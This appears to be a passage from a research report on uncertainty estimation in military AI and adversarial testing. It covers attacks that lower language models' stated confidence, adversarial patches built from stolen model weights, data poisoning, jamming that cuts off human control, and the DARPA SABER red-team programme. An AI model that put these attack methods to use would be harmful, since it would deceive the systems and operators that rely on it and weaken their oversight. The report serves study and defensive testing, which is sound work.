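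For noise jamming, the policy earns 30 if its signal avoids the jammer's band and loses 100 if the jammer covers it completely. For partial overlap, the reward is the ratio of signal to interference plus noise. Suppose one frequency always gives a reward of 10, and another is clear 85% of the time and completely jammed otherwise. The second averages 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 100, or 10.5, so a deep Q-network that has learned these averages will choose it. A radar guiding a missile in its last seconds might need the reliable frequency, but a network that outputs only average rewards can't identify it.

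An ensemble wouldn't solve this, because all its members could correctly agree on 10.5. The policy would have to estimate the spread of possible rewards. Disagreement between networks would be more useful for detecting that the jammer had changed its behavior. Wang and colleagues used jammers that switched type in a fixed sequence, back and forth through a sequence, or at random, but a real opponent may adapt to the radar's choices.

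The two fields appear to be coming together. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) presents anti-jamming policies designed for uncertain observations and cites earlier research on policies under attack and on estimating risk over several steps.

### Language models that advise staff

A headquarters may also use a language model to summarise reports or suggest a course of action, and ask it to include a confidence figure, such as "80%", in its answer. This works even when the supplier gives no access to the model's internal probabilities, but the figure may not match them.

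In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes to a question that would lower the model's stated confidence without changing the question's meaning much. They replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words, removed words and added typing errors. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. The table shows the effect of the attack that replaces, swaps and removes words.

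| Model | Average fall in confidence | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% |

The answers were less stable than the confidence scores. For the two smaller models, more than two in five correct answers changed, but average confidence fell by less than eight points. Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from the questions one at a time. The answers changed more and more often, yet average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Such scores are therefore a poor warning of corrupted input. Staff would probably learn more by rewording the question several times and checking whether the answer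 stays the same.

Another attack added a fixed string of words to the system's standing instructions, where it affects every later question. In the worst case, it lowered the average confidence of Llama-3-8B by 29.5 points, compared with 1.3 for randomly chosen words. The string had much less effect on GPT-3.5, though a more natural-sounding version lowered that model's confidence by up to 16.7 points. The defences were weak because automatically rewording the prompts also changed the stated confidence on clean questions, and filters let most attacks through.

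Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks meant to lower a model's confidence. False certainty is more dangerous to a commander, but they left out attacks meant to raise confidence because the models already reported high confidence, often around 90%, with little room to rise. They did find that confidence shifted a great deal when the prompt explicitly told the model to behave differently. An enemy who could plant such an instruction in a captured document might be able to raise or lower the reported confidence at will, although the study didn't test this. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

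### Thresholds for military action

*Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article by Ayla Reed for the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a military standard under which every piece of digital information carries a measure of its uncertainty. Commanders would decide in advance how much certainty each kind of action needs.

Her example is a system that identifies satellites from infrared data. If it is more than 95% certain, it updates the official catalogue automatically. If it is 75% to 95% certain, it looks for a match in intercepted signals that is also more than 75% certain, or asks a person to check.

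Even when the two models agree, the cross-check may not justify an automatic update. Suppose an object is equally likely to be either of two satellites, and the infrared and signals models each identify it correctly 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the models are right 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%, of the time when they agree, which is below the 95% needed for an automatic update. That percentage is lower if one deception can fool both sensors.

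Reed also wants systems to combine the uncertainties from each component, so that a commander watching drone video would know how far to trust the sensor, the video link and the intelligence used to choose the target. If each is 95% likely to be sound, independently of the others, the chance that all three are sound is 86%. For 20 independent components at 98% each, it is 67%. She acknowledges that in very complex systems the combined uncertainty may be too large to be useful, but argues that the separate figures would still show which components are in doubt. However, an intruder who can replace the video may also be able to replace the uncertainty figures attached to it.

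*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023) treats high uncertainty as a reason to collect data. If a model's predictions about a particular enemy tank become uncertain, perhaps because of new camouflage, soldiers gather and label new images, retrain the model and redeploy it. To measure the uncertainty, Moore adapts a method with three networks. One makes the prediction, and the other two learn how far the true value tends to lie above or below that prediction. The system scales these distances until the resulting interval contains the true value for a chosen share of the collected examples. This is a concept paper and does not test the proposed cycle.

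### Choosing a response

The right confidence threshold for acting depends on what happens if the system doesn't act. Suppose a drone's correct action scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and waiting scores 0. The drone should then act only if it is more than 90% certain that the action is correct. If waiting exposes it to enemy fire and scores −4, the threshold drops to 50%. A fixed threshold can't be right in both situations, and an enemy can move the drone from the first to the second by firing at it.

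For a moving vehicle, abstaining usually means stopping, and robots in crowds are known to freeze when every path looks risky.

Slowing down gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less severe. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) encouraged this by multiplying the uncertainty penalty by the robot's speed. Lütjens and colleagues built on that paper in 2018 but dropped the multiplication because slowing down isn't always safe, for example on a motorway or when someone is chasing the vehicle. A fixed-wing drone also stalls if it flies too slowly.

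Gathering data may mean looking again from another angle, which takes seconds, or Moore's retraining, which takes much longer. Neither starts if the model is confidently wrong. The enemy may also control what the soldiers collect. If the soldiers photograph decoys and label them as tanks, retraining will teach the model to classify decoys as tanks.

Switching to a simpler mode works if that mode doesn't depend on the corrupted input and stays accurate for long enough, as navigation without satellites must. Lütjens and colleagues also warn that suddenly switching to a safety controller can make a vehicle unpredictable to those around it. They prefer to let uncertainty influence every decision, so that the vehicle keeps its distance before an emergency arises.

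Asking a person helps if the link works, the person has time and the information on screen is better than what the model had. Reed cites research in which people working with unmanned vehicles performed better when the display showed uncertainty. She also cites findings that experts and lay people misread even accurate probabilities because they rely on mental shortcuts.

An enemy can exploit handovers to overload the operator. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each drone asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes two minutes. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If cheap decoys or short bursts of jamming double the number of requests, each hour brings 80 minutes of work, and the backlog grows by 20 minutes an hour. The operator may start approving requests unread, or raise the alarm threshold so far that real attacks go undetected too. Handovers may also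 be visible from the ground. If a drone circles whenever it asks for help, an enemy watching it can try different signals and learn which ones trigger the alarm.

Engineers can limit the damage by giving each drone a safe action to take if nobody answers, and by ranking requests by the severity of their consequences. If all ten drones send requests within a minute, the requests probably have the same cause, and the system can combine them so that the operator answers once. A safe action such as flying home still takes the drone off its mission, which may be the enemy's only goal.

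## Military testing: the DARPA SABER programme and what it can measure

It is hard to tell in a simulator whether decoys could overload a drone's operator, because the result depends on the terrain, the radio link and the operator as well as the model. DARPA is now paying contractors to attack military AI systems outdoors. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is forming a red team, a group that plays the enemy in a test. The team will attack ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

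Bastian (2025), SABER's manager, set out the programme's hypothesis in slides for bidders: a red team that combines physical attacks, adversarial AI, cyber attack and electronic warfare should assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without those techniques. The hypothesis is about how well the red team performs, so DARPA could confirm it without learning how vulnerable the vehicles are compared with other systems.

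### Combining the attacks

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model itself. His slides show eight places where an enemy could interfere, including the scene, the sensors, the training database and the finished model.

The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), limits the red team to attacks that work through the AI. The team may break into a vehicle's computer and change the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. It may also steal the weights and use them to improve another attack, for instance by computing an adversarial patch and printing it on glare-resistant material, which combines cyber, adversarial AI and physical methods. With the stolen weights, the team could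 also design the patch to keep the model's uncertainty low.

In the drone exercise, electronic attack may cut off the human operator's control, leaving the AI to fly the drone. The red team can then feed the drone's sensors misleading data. Jamming the operator's link also prevents the drone from getting human help when the AI's uncertainty rises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
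| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Measure of performance | Average speed | Mission success rate |
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

The ground vehicle probably runs software from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme, since DARPA didn't correct a bidder who assumed it did. DARPA (2026) describes that software as a set of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can work on any ground vehicle.

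Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments. The red team uses only existing tools in the first, which gives a baseline, and adds the new ones in the other three. This is a weak test of the hypothesis because the team will have spent months studying the same vehicle by the last experiment, so some of its improvement may come from practice. The plan doesn't include a second team with equal practice and only the old tools, which would separate the effect of the new tools from that of practice.

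### Contracts, and no published results

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3,888,370 contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily (2026), a site that republishes federal contract notices. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs from that day to 31 January 2028. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

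Making AI systems more robust is outside SABER's scope, though the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states, in answer to a bidder's question, that the programme does not seek work on defence. Some of the coverage gives the wrong impression. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) presents the work as defence in its headline, and Kitware also writes of protecting systems against attack.

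DARPA originally expected to start in November 2025. If the 24 months run from 1 February 2026 instead, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Their absence is weak evidence of how the experiments went, or even of whether they are on schedule, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

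The programme's first official notice, in January 2025, stated that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks therefore remained unknown. A year later, DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, still said almost the same, but called the risks "largely unknown".

DARPA's statement still holds on public evidence. RAND's patch test on a real Jeep gave the attacker full knowledge of the models, and the published studies that used the Jammertest trials didn't test signals designed to fool a particular model. The statement is also narrower than it may seem, because armies have jammed and deceived each other's sensors for decades, and some of those methods will harm an AI system whether or not anyone designed them to.

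### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA measures the red team with a single number:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1, and DARPA may choose different ones for the two exercises. The target is a 40% improvement on the baseline by the ninth month of each exercise.

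Suppose the weights are equal, an attack cuts the vehicle's speed by 20%, and T and C are both 0.5. P is 0.8 and the score is 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the team then reduces T and C to 0.2, the score rises to 2.5. This 50% improvement is well above the target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. It is reasonable to reward cheaper and faster attacks because they are a greater threat, but the three components are needed separately to show how much damage the attacks do.

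In his slides, Bastian calls the inverse of this score a proxy for operational security risk. The inverse falls as attacks require fewer resources and do more damage, so a low value would indicate high risk.

### What SABER requires about uncertainty

SABER doesn't require the systems under attack to produce uncertainty estimates, the red team to attack them, or either side to record them. Bastian's slides list "uncertainty estimation" among the ground vehicle's AI components, alongside its route-planning software. This suggests that the vehicle produces estimates the red team could attack, but the slides don't describe how the estimation works or what the vehicle does with the results.

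The performance measures may even penalise a useful uncertainty estimate. Suppose an attack makes one vehicle slow from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour because its uncertainty has risen, and it arrives safely. Another vehicle does not detect the attack, takes a bad route and also averages 10 before it gets stuck. P is 0.5 for both. Similarly, a drone that holds fire because its uncertainty about the target is high has failed its mission, and so has one that strikes the wrong target, although the difference would matter a great deal to a commander.

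Some of DARPA's plans would suit a test of uncertainty well. DARPA will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access to "hidden-box", which presumably means the team can't even query the model. It will also experiment with how stealthy the attacks are, and will judge the red team partly by its effect on the decisions of the system's human supervisor. An uncertainty score is supposed to prevent attacks that mislead the model without alerting that supervisor. The T in DARPA's formula won't show whether it does, because T is the attacker's time, not the time the defender takes to notice.

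### What a field test would have to record

To judge an uncertainty estimate, engineers would need the vehicle to log every uncertainty score with the time, starting well before the attack. The red team would have to log when each attack first reached a sensor and what it was meant to do. Engineers could then compare the scores before and during the attack, but other conditions always change as a vehicle moves, so they would also need runs over the same ground, in similar light, with no attack.

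Comparing attacks with harmless disturbances is also useful. If the red team puts up an adversarial patch on some runs, it should put up an ordinary poster of the same size on others. If the uncertainty score rises equally for both, it is detecting unfamiliar objects rather than attacks. For attacks on the camera, dust and low sun would be the harmless disturbances.

The engineers should fix the alarm threshold before the test and then count missed attacks and false alarms at that threshold. They should sort the missed attacks by whether they changed the vehicle's route, and count false alarms per hour of driving. Both counts will be small in a one-week experiment. If the alarm sounds in 16 of 20 attacked runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Thirty hours without a false alarm would still be consistent with a true rate of one every ten hours.

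An alarm can also count as a successful detection but come too late to be useful. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in five seconds. If the score takes three seconds to cross the threshold and the operator takes two more to react, the vehicle will reach an obstacle 25 metres ahead before the operator reacts.

Finally, testers would need to record whether acting on the alarm helped the mission. This would require some runs that log the alarm without letting the vehicle or the operator respond to it. The table gives invented success rates for the four combinations.

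| | Alarm ignored | Alarm acted on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 90% |
| Attack | 50% | 70% |

Here the alarm saves 20 missions in every 100 that come under attack, and false alarms spoil 5 in every 100 that don't. Acting on it therefore pays only if the enemy attacks more than one mission in five. (This treats all failures as equal. If an ignored alarm can lead to a strike on the wrong target, it pays much sooner.)

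Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 70% takes roughly 90 attacked missions in each column. A seven-day experiment with ten missions a day provides only 70 in all. Testers would therefore have to combine field tests with simulations, and the field tests might mainly serve to check whether the simulated scores resemble the real ones.

Testers would have to repeat all of this with an adaptive red team that also tries to keep the score low. SABER's different levels of access would make that easy to arrange.

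The SABER exercises may not show how an attack spreads from one vehicle to others, such as when a deceived drone passes on false reports, because DARPA told bidders to assume that the systems operate independently. DARPA might still experiment with swarms.

### What the Army has asked for

Other military offices have invited proposals for research that bears more directly on uncertainty. These calls don't require any weapon to meet a standard, and they aren't evidence that anyone has a method that works.

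*TDAC BAA Research Topics* (Bond, 2022) describes the research that the Army's Transformation Decision Analysis Center wants. The centre evaluates AI systems but doesn't build them. It complains that evaluators either treat a system as a black box, trusting soldiers' lives to algorithms whose training data may come from doubtful sources, or examine only the algorithm and its data. It wants tools that assess the whole system, including its users and its vulnerability to physical, electronic and cyber attack.

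Uncertainty quantification appears there as one of several mathematical techniques that could help "model and assess" AI systems. This could mean two things. An evaluator can use a computer model of a drone and a limited number of flights to estimate how uncertain a prediction about the drone's performance is. The drone can also estimate, in flight, how uncertain it is about what its camera shows. The wording fits the evaluator's estimate at least as well as the drone's, and a proposal that dealt only with the evaluator's would seem to qualify.

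The Army's Armaments Center issued a call in March 2026 that is more specific about threats. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026), the center is seeking ways to identify poisoned data and manipulated inputs, certify that datasets are complete, and explain why a model gives a particular output, with a measure of confidence in that explanation. Confidence in the explanation is different from confidence in the output. A system could assign 99% confidence to the explanation that it classified a vehicle as a tank because of its turret, even if the turret was a plywood fake and the classification was wrong.

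The centre also wants a new standard for accepting AI software. An inspector can trace each requirement of ordinary software to the code that fulfils it, but no particular line of a neural network makes it recognise tanks. The centre therefore wants metrics to show whether a model meets its requirements, and a list of the ways the model could fail. An uncertainty measure might be one such metric, although the centre doesn't ask for one in the published summary. Companies can submit ideas until March 2031, so the call is unlikely to produce a standard soon. AI assurance is only one of many topics in the call, which mainly concerns weapons and munitions, according to the procurement site Sweetspot.

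### Uncertainty as evidence for certification

A proposal from January 2026 goes further and would make uncertainty part of the evidence for approving a system. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, a paper with authors from Sandia National Laboratories, deal with AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as drones and autonomous vehicles. They suggest grading such systems on five levels for each quality that matters. For robustness, the levels would be roughly:

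1. informal tests of a few scenarios
2. documented tests that cover the expected conditions
3. systematic tests that use measurements to choose new scenarios and put numbers on the limits of performance
4. statistical guarantees, such as those of conformal prediction, with monitoring during use
5. mathematical proof that the whole system behaves as required, with safety mechanisms that are also proved to work

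Uncertainty estimates could supply evidence at several of these levels. But an enemy who changes the data can break the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, so a level 4 rating earned in tests without attacks might no longer be justified once a war starts. A certificate would have to specify which attacks it covers and up to what size.

One of the paper's examples is a requirement that a system keep its uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather. On its own, this would be a bad rule because the easiest way to satisfy it is to build an overconfident model, and an overconfidence attack would help the system pass. A requirement that errors stay below a stated rate whenever uncertainty is below 0.3 would be much harder to satisfy by accident.

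Darling and colleagues illustrate the idea with their work on detecting drones in camera images. They generate artificial images in which they can vary the drone's type, size and pose, the terrain, the weather and the time of day, add birds as distractions, and alter the drone's appearance as an enemy might. They then measure the detector's uncertainty, mainly with ensembles, and look for images where it is high. They generate more images like those, retrain the detector and measure again.

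So far they report that the detector is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high. They call this finding preliminary and give no figures for its strength. They haven't determined which conditions cause the uncertainty, where to set an alarm threshold, or how much testing is enough. The finding shows that the uncertainty score is useful in their tests, but not that it stays useful when someone is trying to deceive the detector.

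Another limitation is that their procedure looks for weaknesses where uncertainty is high, so it would miss a camouflage pattern that makes the detector confidently label a drone as a bird. They know what is in each artificial image, so they could also search for confident errors directly and generate more images like those. They should then also test the retrained detector on real images, because lower uncertainty on artificial ones may only show that it has adapted to them.

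### Testing recovery as well as detection

The FAIREST framework, developed by a team led from Virginia Tech for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, deals with what happens after performance drops. *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a summary from SERC, the research centre that managed the project, defines operational resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to adversity that threatens a mission's critical functions. SABER's ratio of performance with and without an attack doesn't measure recovery separately.

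The team derived eight things a test should cover: detecting the degradation, finding its cause, responding, evaluating the response, the operator's confidence, the operator's readiness, assurance that the response is carried out properly, and retesting. The project calls these testable requirements, but they are proposals for the offices that plan tests, and no system has to meet them yet.

An uncertainty score could help with the first item and perhaps with the operator's confidence. It is much less useful for finding the cause, which could be jamming, fog or a dirty lens. An operator who promptly switches to a backup camera gains nothing if the problem is fog. A field test based on FAIREST would therefore need to record what the system or its operator identified as the cause, and whether that was correct.

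In the team's simulation of a route through a minefield, the strategy based on FAIREST hit fewer mines than a model whose performance had degraded. This supports the modest claim that responding to a degraded model can be better than continuing to follow it. A harder test would compare the strategy with a simple rule, such as stopping whenever the model's uncertainty rises, and let an opponent choose how the model degrades.
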